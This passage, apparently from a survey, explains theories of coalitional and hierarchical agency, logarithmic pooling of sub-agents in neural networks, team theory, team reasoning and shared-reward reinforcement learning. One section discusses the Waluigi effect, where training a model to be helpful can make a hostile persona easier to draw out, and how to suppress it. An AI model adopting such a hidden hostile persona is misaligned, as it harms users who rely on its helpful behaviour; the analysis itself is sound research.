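Ngo instead proposes that the sub-agents agree on an incentive-compatible decision procedure, meaning one that each sub-agent does best by following honestly. Adding up reported utilities doesn't qualify, because a sub-agent can get its way by exaggerating, just as B could get A's help by overstating the value of that help.

Ngo's main example is the old rule for sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses. If Alice cuts the cake into two pieces she values equally, she is guaranteed half by her own valuation. Bob gets at least half by his valuation because he chooses. They don't need to trust each other or compare their utilities.

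The cut-and-choose rule guarantees each person a fair share, but someone can sometimes get more by being dishonest. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob wants only chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets about three quarters of the cake. Bob still gets slightly more than half of the chocolate, so he has no reason to abandon the procedure. Ensuring that nobody gains by leaving is weaker than ensuring that nobody gains by being dishonest, but it may be what a coalition of sub-agents needs most.

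Other simple procedures include voting, choosing at random who decides, giving each sub-agent sole charge of one type of decision, and letting one sub-agent choose which other one to delegate to. Ngo suggests that sub-agents should bargain over procedures instead of results because they cannot foresee every decision they will face. For example, if two sub-agents agree that one handles money and the other handles health, their agreement also covers many decisions that neither has thought of.

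Ngo acknowledges a drawback to this. An observer can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do from its beliefs and goal, but a procedure that turns sub-agents' wishes into decisions has neither. It is not yet clear why a coalition that decides by such a procedure would count as one agent.

### Markets for beliefs, auctions for actions, votes for values

To restore beliefs and goals to the whole, Ngo turns to active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent constantly predicts what it will observe. When a prediction fails, the agent can revise it or act to make it come true, and its goals are the predictions it finds easier to fulfil than to revise. The agent averages conflicting predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. Sub-agents with their own interests could exploit this average by exaggerating their confidence, so Ngo replaces it with three mechanisms.

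A prediction market would combine the sub-agents' beliefs. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim turns out to be true. A sub-agent that thinks the claim 70% likely gains 0.1 on average by buying a share at 0.6, and loses if it buys shares in claims it doesn't believe. The market price then serves as the whole agent's belief. Ngo cites a related result by Andrew Critch, in which merging agents bet their influence on their disagreements, so those that predict well gain power.

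A market of this kind is not enough for actions, because a sub-agent can profit from predicting one step of a plan but needs control of every step to carry the plan out. Ngo therefore proposes an auction in which sub-agents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns. In a single auction, a rational bidder should not pay more than it expects to receive, but in a long series a sub-agent might overbid to mislead or bankrupt its rivals. The economy of minds described earlier avoided strategic bidding by fixing its agents' bids, an option that Ngo's sub-agents would not have.

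Values are harder still, because no later event proves a value right. Following Newberry and Ord's proposal for a parliament of moral views, Ngo suggests that the sub-agents vote. The outcome is then drawn at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Suppose two sub-agents have half the votes each. Each has a favourite outcome worth 10 to it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 7 to both. If they vote for their favourites, each expects 5, so both gain if they both switch to the compromise. However, Ngo points out that a sub-agent may adopt an extreme position at the start to win larger concessions.

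The market prices would be the whole agent's beliefs, and the result of the vote would be its goals. Ngo hypothesizes that sub-agents bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination. Nobody has proved this, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative.

### Rule by a randomly chosen part

A coalition that breaks the independence axiom may not last. Suppose its sub-agents choose whichever outcome maximises the product of their gains, a standard rule from bargaining theory. Critics of Ngo's theory point out that the sub-agents could instead draw lots for a leader and let it pursue its own goal from then on. This would end the coalition and leave a leader that maximises expected utility.

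Ngo answers that choosing a leader at random is wasteful. In the voting example, it gives each sub-agent an expected 5, while the compromise gives each 7. Ngo is right whenever good compromises exist. But when Alice and Bob divide ten cakes, and each extra cake is worth as much as the last, drawing lots gives each an expected five, the same as an equal split, so the coalition gives them no higher expected payoff.

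Ngo also concedes that coalitions are somewhat unstable, as countries sometimes become dictatorships, but adds that dictatorships tend to fall behind countries that avoid dictatorship. This comparison only weakly supports a claim about minds, which rarely face such competition between forms of internal government. It also doesn't explain how sub-agents could enforce agreements without an outside enforcer. *Coalitional agency* tentatively suggests that an agent benefits from a habit of keeping its past self's commitments, because if it breaks them, it has no reason to expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now.

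### Wholes and parts of the same kind

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit asks for a mathematical theory of agents, such as companies or states, that are composed of other agents. Kulveit requires that the whole and its parts be the same type of object, that the theory be able to describe real situations, and that the objects represent something like beliefs and goals.

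A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails the first requirement, because a contract is not an agent and cannot join a larger group as one. Harsanyi's theorem does well here, since it takes utility functions and returns a utility function. Ngo's procedures fail until the market prices and votes turn them back into something with beliefs and goals. The weighted sum does badly on the second requirement. Kulveit wants to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company trying to make its employees more loyal, or a whole gaining power at its parts' expense. Once Alice's and Bob's utilities are terms in a sum, they can no longer conflict with it.

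Kulveit's practical test of whether a group is an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The test is to treat the group as having beliefs and desires and see whether this helps to predict what it does. This usually works for a company and fails for a crowd in a shopping centre. The group's beliefs may even differ from those of its members. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies this idea, which it takes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, to future groups of AI agents such as fully automated corporations. Suppose three agents will release a program only if it is both tested and secure. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only tested, and one thinks it is only secure. If they vote on each question separately, both votes pass two to one, so the group releases a program that two of its three members would have held back.

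A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue suggested a more exact test, using a simple model. A decision counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best choice. Suppose two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin, and both flip. Each flip can be intended, because flipping is the best choice for an agent that expects an opponent to anticipate any fixed choice. But the pair has no collective intent. The two flips make all four results equally likely, and no goal makes that the single best choice for the pair. If the pair wanted two heads, for example, both agents would choose heads. By the same test, a coalition that tosses a coin for a cake is not one agent, even if all its members are content with the toss.

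### Pooling probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) develops a theory that meets Kulveit's first requirement. The theory represents every agent, whether the whole or a part, as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. As in active inference, an agent prefers outcomes it considers more probable, so its utility for an outcome *o* is log *P*ᵢ(*o*), the logarithm of the probability it gives to *o*. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose the logarithm because language models mostly learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text.

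The parts combine by logarithmic pooling,

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ,

where the weights β are non-negative and add up to 1, and *Z* scales the result so that the probabilities also add up to 1. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum in another form, because multiplying powers of probabilities adds up weighted logarithms. The whole does not simply pick the outcome with the highest sum, however. It gives every outcome some probability, and higher sums get more.

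A part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own:

Δᵢ = E_P[log *P*ᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log *P*ᵢ] > 0.

In an invented example of how every part can gain, two parts of one mind are choosing dinner, and both strongly favour pasta. The table uses equal weights to compare logarithmic pooling with linear pooling, which takes the ordinary average.

| | Pasta | Soup | Salad | Expected utility for each part |
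|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| Second part alone | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |
| Linear pool | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |

Under logarithmic pooling, each part can nearly veto the dish it dislikes, so most of the probability moves to the dish they both like. Linear pooling is equivalent to choosing one part at random to decide, and each part then often gets the other's second choice.

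Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling cannot make some parts better off without making others worse off. If a distribution generates the outcomes, no other distribution has a higher average log-probability on them, so the weighted gains under a linear pool cannot exceed zero in total. With only two outcomes, two parts that disagree can't both gain from logarithmic pooling either. If they give pasta probabilities of 70% and 90%, the pool gives it about 82%, which is better for the first and worse for the second. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every part for some distributions, as the dinner example illustrates.

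But some sets of parts are incompatible, so at least one part loses however they are weighted. Parts that are nearly copies of the whole can't all gain. When a whole gains by joining a larger group, one of its parts may lose. For example, a person who gains by joining a hard-working team may find it harder to satisfy their wish to sleep. This is one of the conflicts between levels that Kulveit wanted a theory to express.

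The theory models less bargaining than the word "coalition" suggests, because the parts do not choose their weights, misreport their utilities or leave. Its test of whether each part gains from the coalition compares that part only with itself acting alone, whereas the core in cooperative game theory also requires that no subgroup could do better by leaving together. Treating predictions as wishes is a further idealisation, since a forecaster can be sure of rain without wanting it.

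### What follows for trained models

One application concerns the Waluigi effect, an informal observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile persona. "Luigi" is the helpful persona and "Waluigi" its opposite. Lee and colleagues consider a case where Luigi's weight rises but the model's overall distribution hardly changes. If the other components that agree with Luigi keep at least their old weights, the weight of components that oppose Luigi has to rise to offset the increase.

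This is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the model hardly changing. Developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change, and if they allow enough change, the theorem does not imply that Waluigi must grow. However, developers also commonly limit how much training can change a model, so the condition is plausible.

A second theorem compares two ways of making a bad outcome less likely, under the same small limit on how much the model may change. To a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the likelihood more than only strengthening Luigi. Using this in practice would require a way to isolate a component like Waluigi in a real network, which the theorem doesn't provide.

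Finding components is not enough, because the paper also shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different parts, from two up. For two parts with equal weights, one can multiply the probabilities by any positive numbers to get the first part, divide them by the same numbers to get the second, and rescale both. Pooling the two returns the original distribution. One could split the probabilities in a weather forecast into "sub-agents" the same way. Requiring every part to gain narrows the choice, but it does not show that the parts correspond to anything inside the network.

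Lee and colleagues write that the parts need not be interpretable to people or correspond to any circuit or persona in a trained model. Their theorems establish only what must hold if a model contains such parts.

### Whether minds contain agents at all

Some critics doubt that the components worth studying are agents. The parts of a human mind have different abilities and tendencies, but this doesn't show that each part has goals and negotiates with the others. One objection to Kulveit is that the idea of a mind made of sub-agents has long been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that describing a mind this way is not very useful. The strongest reading of Ngo's theory also has counterexamples, such as a simple chess program that searches ahead, scores positions with a fixed formula, and pursues a goal competently without sub-agents.

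Ngo replies that such programs work in narrow domains, but that an agent that has to form new concepts will have parts that understand the world in different terms. Forcing those parts into one scheme loses information. One part may produce a clever plan while another, which can't follow the plan's reasoning, recognises from experience that similar plans fail. A coalition can let the second part influence the decision. This is a good argument for keeping several models of the world, but it does not establish that the models need interests of their own.

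Evolution gives a reason to expect less conflict among a person's organs than among people in a community. The organs survive or die together, so they have little to gain by competing, while people can prosper at one another's expense. Similarly, developers usually train a language model as one network with one measure of success. Sub-agents might still form inside it, and the conversational reasoning traces described earlier are compatible with that, but the training does not reward them separately.

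Very close cooperation may also turn agents into mere parts. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms. Some sting, others digest food or keep the colony afloat, and none can live alone. A biologist can predict most of what the colony does without asking what its members want. If sub-agents in an AI system became parts in this way, Minsky's model would fit them better than Ngo's.

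Ngo's longer-term plan would test this by searching a network's internal activity for the patterns of interaction that a finished theory predicts, and then measuring how much of the model's behaviour the sub-agents explain. Ngo imagines that the largest sub-agents might account for 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and the next level down for 80% of the rest, leaving 4% unexplained. If a description without sub-agents predicted the same choices equally well, it would be simpler, and there would be little reason to speak of a coalition.

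## Teams: acting for the group at a cost to oneself

Ngo's sub-agents stay in their coalition because each expects to do better inside it than outside. A team has to work even when some members would do better by leaving, or by staying and doing less. Economists have studied how team members should act when they know different things, and AI researchers have studied when a member may stop working toward the goal. Sacrifice plays little part in either theory, but it matters more to the philosophers and game theorists who study how a member decides what to do.

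### One payoff, different information

The economist Marschak (1955) introduced the team as a particularly simple form of organisation in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, and later developed the theory with Roy Radner. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. In game-theoretic terms, they all have the same payoff function.

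Suppose a company receives an order worth 10, which either of two depots could fill at a cost of 4. Each depot has the item in stock half the time, independently of the other, and knows only its own stock. If both ship whenever they can, the customer gets the item three-quarters of the time. But a quarter of the time the company pays for two shipments, so its average profit is 3.5. If only one depot ever ships, the average is 3. If the first depot tells the second whether it has the item, and the second ships only when the first cannot, the average is 4.5. The message is therefore worth sending only if it costs less than 1 per order.

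Most of team theory consists of problems like this one. *Incentives in Teams* describes the members' task as maximising the team's payoff by choosing rules for observing, communicating and deciding. Neither depot has a reason to lie about its stock, because neither cares which of them fills the order. If each earned a commission on its own shipments, the second depot might ship even after hearing that the first had the item.

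A team of this kind can fail only through ignorance, mistakes or badly chosen rules. The members' rules also have to be compatible. If each depot's rule is to leave the order to the other, neither ships it, even though both are completely loyal to the team.

### A convoy and ordinary traffic

Drivers who agree to travel in convoy act as a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic do not, even though they coordinate their movements by following signs and the rules of the road. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) set out to define this difference in formal logic.

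The difference cannot be in how the drivers move. Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions*, uses an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people in a park all run to the same tree because it has started to rain. A group of dancers might make exactly the same movements because their choreography calls for them to meet there, but only the dancers are doing something together.

It is also not enough for each driver to intend to do their part. Suppose one driver leads another home until the follower recognises the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this. If the leader then realises that they don't know where the follower lives, these intentions don't stop them from speeding away without a word. Even if this never happens, either driver may wrongly think the arrangement has ended. The follower may take an unexpected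 turn as a sign that the leader is lost, and make other plans. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on.

Levesque and colleagues start their definition with a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that its reason *q* for wanting *p* no longer holds.

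Replacing belief with mutual belief is not enough to extend this single-agent definition to two agents. Two agents mutually believe something when both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on. Suppose the leader privately discovers that the trip is impossible. The leader can no longer have it as a goal, so the drivers no longer share that goal, but they don't yet mutually believe that the trip is impossible. The extended definition requires the shared goal to last until they do, so it implies that they were never jointly committed.

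Levesque and colleagues fix this with a weaker kind of goal. An agent has a *weak goal* if it still wants *p*, or if it has found out that *p* is true or impossible and wants both agents to know it. Two agents are jointly committed to *p* if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that both want it. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved or impossible, or that *q* has lapsed.

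An agent that privately learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible must therefore tell the other. Later versions of the theory extend this duty to learning that the goal has become irrelevant. A follower who recognises the road, for example, has to signal before pulling over. For the same reason, a contractor has to finish the work and also show it to the client.

The commitment requires an agent to keep working on the goal even when it suspects that its partner is about to tell it to stop, so it may waste effort. Levesque and colleagues defend this requirement on the grounds that the agent can count on its partner to tell it if the work is futile, and that the joint effort would fail if agents quit at the first doubt. Cohen and Levesque (1991) similarly say in *Teamwork* that members accept some overhead so that they can share the work in a way that survives certain failures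 and misunderstandings.

This makes a joint commitment sound like a good bargain that a self-interested agent might also accept. Whether the two drivers are a team or a coalition depends largely on *q*, their reason for driving. If *q* is that a hospital needs the cargo, neither may leave for a better-paid job while it is still needed. If *q* includes the condition that neither has a better offer, either may leave once both know about the offer, which makes them a coalition whose members owe each other notice.

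The theory also assumes that agents can always establish mutual belief eventually, which fails if the radio breaks. Levesque and colleagues suggest using *q* to get around this, for example by giving the commitment an expiry date. The agents must also trust each other, because if one doubts the other's goals, they have no joint commitment by this definition.

### From logic to helicopter pilots

Levesque and colleagues directed part of their criticism at a model by Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, which built joint intentions out of individual ones. That work grew into the theory of SharedPlans, which Grosz and Sarit Kraus later expanded. In the expanded version, each member intends to do its own part and intends that the others succeed in theirs, so it has a reason to help them, or at least not to interfere. The members can begin with a partial plan and work out the details as they go.

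Milind Tambe's program STEAM, published in 1997, drew on both theories. Tambe wrote it in Soar, the architecture Minsky had compared with his own theory. STEAM's rules for teamwork were separate from its knowledge of any particular task, so the same rules could be used for simulated helicopter pilots and simulated football players. Before starting a joint step, the agents made sure they were all committed to it. An agent that learned the step was finished, impossible or irrelevant had to tell the others, and if one agent failed, the others could reassign its role.

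The logic of joint commitment ignores the harm a message can do. A military pilot who uses the radio, for example, may give away the helicopter's position. STEAM therefore compared the harm from sending a message with the expected harm from staying silent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a message does the team 1 unit of harm and a misunderstanding would do 20. If there is a 10% chance that the others don't already know the news, silence does 2 units of harm on average, so the agent should send the message. At a 2% chance, the average falls to 0.4 and the agent should stay quiet.

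This is the same problem as the depots', but the agents solve it during the mission. The costs belong to the team, so a pilot in such a team has no reason to consider whether the mission is worth the risk to itself.

### The better equilibrium in Hi-Lo

Team theory normally looks for the best set of rules for all the members at once. But members who choose separately may not settle on the same plan, even if they share a payoff. The simplest example is Hi-Lo, a game in which two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating.

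| | Other player chooses high | Other player chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose high | 2 each | 0 each |
| You choose low | 0 each | 1 each |

Most people find the answer obvious. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) cites an experiment in which 54 of 56 students chose high when it paid ten times as much as low, and the same number chose it when the payoffs were 10 and 9.

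In ordinary game theory, this answer does not follow from the players' rationality. A rational player chooses the best reply to what the other will probably do. If the other player chooses high with probability *p*, high is worth 2*p* on average and low is worth 1 − *p*, so high is better whenever *p* is more than one third. But nothing in the theory implies that *p* is more than one third. A player who knows that the other is rational knows only that the other will choose high if they expect high, and low if they expect low. Both choosing high is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing their choice alone, but so is both choosing low.

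Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the best-known theories of an alternative called team reasoning. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" In Bacharach's definition, which *What Is Team Reasoning?* reproduces, a team reasoner works out the best combination of actions for all the members and does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best of the four combinations is for both players to choose high, so each player chooses high.

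In Gold and Sugden's version, this conclusion follows only if three facts are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. The facts are that both players think of the pair as a single unit that acts, that both want the pair's payoff to be as high as possible, and that one combination of choices is better for the pair than all the others. If both choosing high and both choosing low gave the same payoff, "What should we do?" would have two equally good answers, and asking it would not help the players coordinate.

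Hi-Lo players have identical payoffs, so they are a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, but best-reply reasoning can still lead them both to choose low. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) concludes from a proof by Bacharach that agents that have adopted the group's payoff but still reason as individuals may end up in an equilibrium that is not the best one for the group.

Choosing high does not prove that a player used team reasoning. A player who expects the other to choose at random will also choose high, because its expected payoff is one half, compared with one third for low. Gold and Sugden accept this, and argue that whether an intention is collective depends on the reasoning that produced it.

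Roth, a philosopher at Ohio State University, objects that a team reasoner still has to expect the other player to reason the same way. If this expectation rests on evidence, choosing high looks like an ordinary best reply to a prediction. Roth argues that for team reasoning to be distinct, the expectation would have to be rational without being based on evidence. This is a serious problem for a theory of what rationality requires, but it matters less to an engineer, who can program both agents to reason as a team and tell each that the other does too.

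### Four agents and a common pool

In a public-goods game, unlike in Hi-Lo, an agent gives something up by doing what is best for the group. Suppose four agents have 10 units of money each, and each decides whether to put all of it into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including any who kept their money.

| Number of contributors | Each contributor ends with | Each of the others ends with | Total |
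|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

Each contribution of 10 becomes 16, of which 4 goes back to the contributor and 12 to the other three agents. Contributing therefore costs an agent 6 and raises the group's total by 6, whatever the others do. Four self-interested agents without a binding agreement keep their money and end with 10 each, though they would have had 16 each if all had contributed.

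A coalition can do better if its members can make contracts. Two contributors would end with only 8 each, less than they started with, but three would end with 12 each. Three agents could therefore profit from a contract that binds them all to contribute, even though the fourth would end with 22 without contributing. The agents could also pay one another to contribute. A single contribution gives each of the other three agents 4, so together they could cover the contributor's loss of 6 and still gain.

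*Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira, 2024) uses the word "team" for groups of self-interested agents who decide how much to contribute and may free-ride on the work of others. In its simulations, agents produced more as the standard for passing an evaluation rose, but once the standard was beyond the group's ability, their effort levelled off or fell. Judged by their motives, these agents are not a team. A team member would also stop wasting effort on a hopeless task, but would not hold back on a feasible one to benefit from the work of others.

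### When the others do not contribute

An agent that wants the total to be as large as possible contributes even if nobody else does, because its contribution raises the total from 40 to 46. It ends with 4, while the three agents that gave nothing end with 14 each. Bacharach and Sugden disagree about whether a team member should contribute when the others don't.

Bacharach's theory allows a team member to act for the group at a cost to itself. His team reasoners do what is best for the group, taking into account that some members may not be reasoning as a team. Gold analyzes the two-player case, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the group does at least as well with one cooperator as with none, a team reasoner cooperates whatever it expects from the other player. The public-goods game meets the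 same condition, since every contribution adds 6 to the total.

When one agent's effort achieves nothing alone, whether a team member should work depends on how likely the other agent is to work too. Suppose a job is worth 20 to a pair of agents if both do their halves and nothing otherwise, and the effort for each half counts as a loss of 5. The pair gains 10 if both work and loses 5 if only one does. Suppose also that each agent independently has a 60% chance of thinking as a team member, and otherwise does nothing. If team members follow a rule of working, both agents work 36% of the time and exactly one works 48% of the time. The average gain is 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, so the rule is worth following. If the chance is only 40%, the average is 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8, and team members should not work. At 50%, working and not working are equally good.

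For Sugden, team reasoning explains how people cooperate for mutual advantage. It should not leave anyone worse off by their own standards, and a member should act on it only if they have reason to believe that the others will do the same. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that a country can ratify at any time but that takes effect only when enough others have ratified it. Without assurance about the others, a member of Sugden's kind of team keeps its 10. That assurance might come from public promises, or from experience of a custom such as giving directions to strangers.

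The dispute is about which losses a member should accept. An agent that contributes along with the other three ends with 16. It would have had 22 by keeping its money, but only 10 if nobody had contributed. Sugden's team members accept this loss of 6. A lone contributor ends with 4, which is 6 less than it would have had either by keeping its money or if the whole group had reasoned selfishly. Bacharach's theory permits this loss as well, and he thought identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause.

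Bacharach's answer seems better when the other agents have failed by accident. If three of them have crashed, withholding a contribution would only lose the group another 6. When the others are deliberately free-riding, continuing to contribute rewards them, and after ten rounds the lone contributor has given up 60. Sugden's answer prevents this, but a group whose members all wait for assurance may never start contributing.

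The advice to contribute alone also depends on measuring the group's success by its total payoff. Gold points out that team reasoning does not require this. Bacharach expected a group to prefer any change that helps some members and harms none, and probably to value fairness too. A lone contribution harms the contributor, so the first preference doesn't apply to it. If the group judged outcomes by its worst-off member, it would prefer 10 for everyone to 4 for one and 14 for the rest, and a team reasoner of Bacharach's kind would keep its money.

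### What a team member gives up

It is hard to call any of this a sacrifice if an agent's only payoff is the group's total. Such an agent gains 6 by contributing when no one else does, and it would lose out by keeping its money.

Gold discusses a similar point that the game theorist Ken Binmore makes about the prisoner's dilemma. Binmore holds that payoffs should represent whatever governs a player's choices, including concern for others. A rational player must then defect in a true prisoner's dilemma, so one who cooperates must have been playing a different game. On this view, every rational team member does what it most prefers, like any other rational player, so acting for the group seems to carry no individual cost.

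Gold answers that the payoffs in the table represent what each player would want to achieve *as an individual agent*. When a player asks "What should we do?", the group becomes the unit that is acting, so different payoffs govern the player's choice. The lone contributor is still 6 worse off by the standard it would use if it were deciding for itself.

This answer works well for people, who have both a group and an individual point of view and who still need their sleep when they give it up for a team. Gold and Sugden report that between 40% and 50% of participants typically cooperate in anonymous, one-off prisoner's dilemmas played for money. Bacharach explains this by saying that some players see a problem for "us" and others a problem for "me", and he allowed that the same person could see the same game either way.

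This answer is weaker for an artificial agent that has never had any goal except the group's. There may be no fact about what such an agent would want for itself, and so nothing to compare its choice with. Unlike a pawn that a chess player sacrifices, the agent chooses the move, but it may have no more of its own to lose than the pawn does.

One can still measure the agent's loss in resources. An agent with 4 units of money left can do less in the next round than one with 14, whatever either wants. But if the agent would have spent the money only on the group, the loss is the group's, and a well-designed team would count it as a group loss. In a team of delivery robots, for example, a robot that uses its last battery charge to help a neighbour may leave its own parcels undelivered.

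Sometimes the cost falls on a person outside the group. If each of the four agents manages 10 for a different owner, the owner of the only agent that contributes loses 6 and has good reason to complain, even if the agent has no preference. This is still an individual cost, borne by the owner rather than the agent.

A claim that a team member acts at a cost to itself should specify how the cost is measured. When agent A spends 2 units of computing time helping agent B, A has 2 fewer units to spend, even if it cares only about the group. Whether A has also set aside a goal of its own is a separate question, and it affects what A will do later. If it has, A may return to that goal if something leads it to see the situation as a problem for itself alone.

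## Training agents with a shared reward

Reinforcement learning makes it easy to specify agents that have no individual goals to set aside. The designer writes one reward for the group's result and gives it to every member. In a fleet of delivery robots, for instance, each robot's reward would be the number of parcels the whole fleet delivered that hour. No robot could gain at another's expense, so the robots would have nothing to bargain over. But a robot that receives only the fleet's total can't easily tell whether its own actions helped.

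### One reward, separate views

The standard description of this problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" means that an agent may see only part of the situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agents' actions. In symbols, the process is

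⟨*N*, *S*, {*A*ᵢ}, *P*, *R*, {Ωᵢ}, *O*, γ⟩,

where

- *N* is the number of agents and *S* is the set of possible states of the environment;
- *A*ᵢ is the set of actions open to agent *i*, and *a* is the combination of actions that all the agents choose;
- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that state *s* changes to *s*′ when the agents choose *a*;
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, the same number for every agent;
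- Ωᵢ is the set of things agent *i* can observe, and *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) is the probability that the agents make the observations *o*;
- γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Each agent has a policy πᵢ, which gives the probability of each action given what the agent has seen and done so far. The agents need policies that together maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

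The two depots from team theory are a small example of a Dec-POMDP with a single step. The state is which depots have the item, each depot observes only its own stock, and the reward is the company's profit. A Dec-POMDP is essentially Marschak and Radner's team extended over time. But in their theory, someone who knows the probabilities works out the best rules, while learning agents have to find good rules by trial and error. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, by Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), starts from a more general model in which every agent has its own reward, and treats the team as the case where *R*₁ = *R*₂ = … = *R*.

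Training a single controller to choose every agent's actions could avoid the problem. But with eight actions per agent, the controller would have to consider 64 combinations for two agents and more than a billion for ten. It would also need every agent's observations at all times.

### What an agent can learn from the total

Suppose each agent chooses between an action that adds 1 to the shared reward and an action that adds nothing, and early in training they all choose at random. To compare its two actions, an agent has to detect a difference of 1 among the fluctuations caused by the others' choices. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about two tries of each action if there is one other agent, and about 200 if there are 100 others. Rewarding the agents with the group's average instead of its total would not help, because it shrinks the difference and the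 fluctuations equally.

Each agent learns while the others are also learning, so their behaviour keeps changing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) cites 1998 work by Claus and Boutilier on agents that learn independently from a shared reward. These agents could not distinguish their partner's experiments from chance events, and failed at a game with just two players and three actions each.

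Training also does not always solve Hi-Lo, a game in which both players do best if they both choose high. If both agents start out choosing low more than two thirds of the time, learning makes them choose low even more often.

### Agents that learn to do nothing

An agent may even learn to stay idle while its group succeeds. Sunehag and colleagues illustrate this with two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. If the better player scores with 50% of shots and the weaker one with 20%, the team loses 0.3 goals on average whenever the weaker player takes a shot that the better one could have taken. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot, and never gets the practice that might have made it a second scorer. The researchers saw the same thing when they trained a central controller for two agents. Once one agent became useful, the other's experiments interfered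 with it, so the controller learned to keep the second agent inactive.

This differs from free-riding in the public-goods game, where the free-rider ended up better off than the contributors. When the reward is shared, an idle agent gets the same reward as the busy agents, and would get more if it learned to help. It has a reason to contribute, but needs better information about what its own actions achieve.

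### Difference rewards

Working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result is called credit assignment. The difference reward does this by comparing the result with what it would have been without the agent:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ).

Here *G* is the group's result, *z* is everything the agents did, and *z*₋ᵢ is the same with agent *i*'s actions removed.

For example, three rovers are exploring a planet with sites worth 10, 6 and 4. Two rovers at one site collect the same data, so the site counts only once. Rovers A and B are both at the site worth 10 and C is at the site worth 6, for a total of 16. The table gives A's reward under three schemes.

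| Reward scheme | A stays with B | A moves to the empty site |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the site A visits | 10 | 4 |
| Shared reward | 16 | 20 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 |

Moving would raise the total by 4, but A would not move if it were rewarded for its own site. The shared reward gives A a reason to move, but it also changes whenever B or C does something different. The difference reward is 0 while A duplicates B's work, however well C is doing, and rises by the same 4 as the total when A moves.

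*A Survey of Collectives* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2004) explains that this works because the subtracted term does not depend on what A does, so A can increase its difference reward only by increasing the group's result. Tumer and Wolpert call a reward with this property factored. They also want rewards to have high learnability, meaning that a reward depends much more on the agent's own actions than on everyone else's. A shared reward is factored, but in a large group its learnability is low. They compare it to stock options, which motivate employees less in large companies because employees there can hardly see their own effect on the share price.

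A fair division of credit can be worse for training. The Shapley value would give A 5 for staying, because A and B would share the credit for the first site, but only 4 for moving. Difference rewards are not a fair division and need not add up to the group's total. In the starting position they are 0, 0 and 6, although the group earned 16. They would be a poor way to divide a coalition's earnings, but this does no harm in training, where no earnings have to be divided.

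B's difference reward is also 0, so A and B may both move to the empty site at the same time and lower the total to 10. Difference rewards make it easier to learn from a single change, but they do not coordinate simultaneous changes.

The designer also has to know what would have happened without the agent, which Sunehag and colleagues say is often impractical. When designers can calculate this, the benefit may be large. In a congestion problem, where agents do badly if too many choose the same option, Tumer and Wolpert report results orders of magnitude better than with a shared reward.

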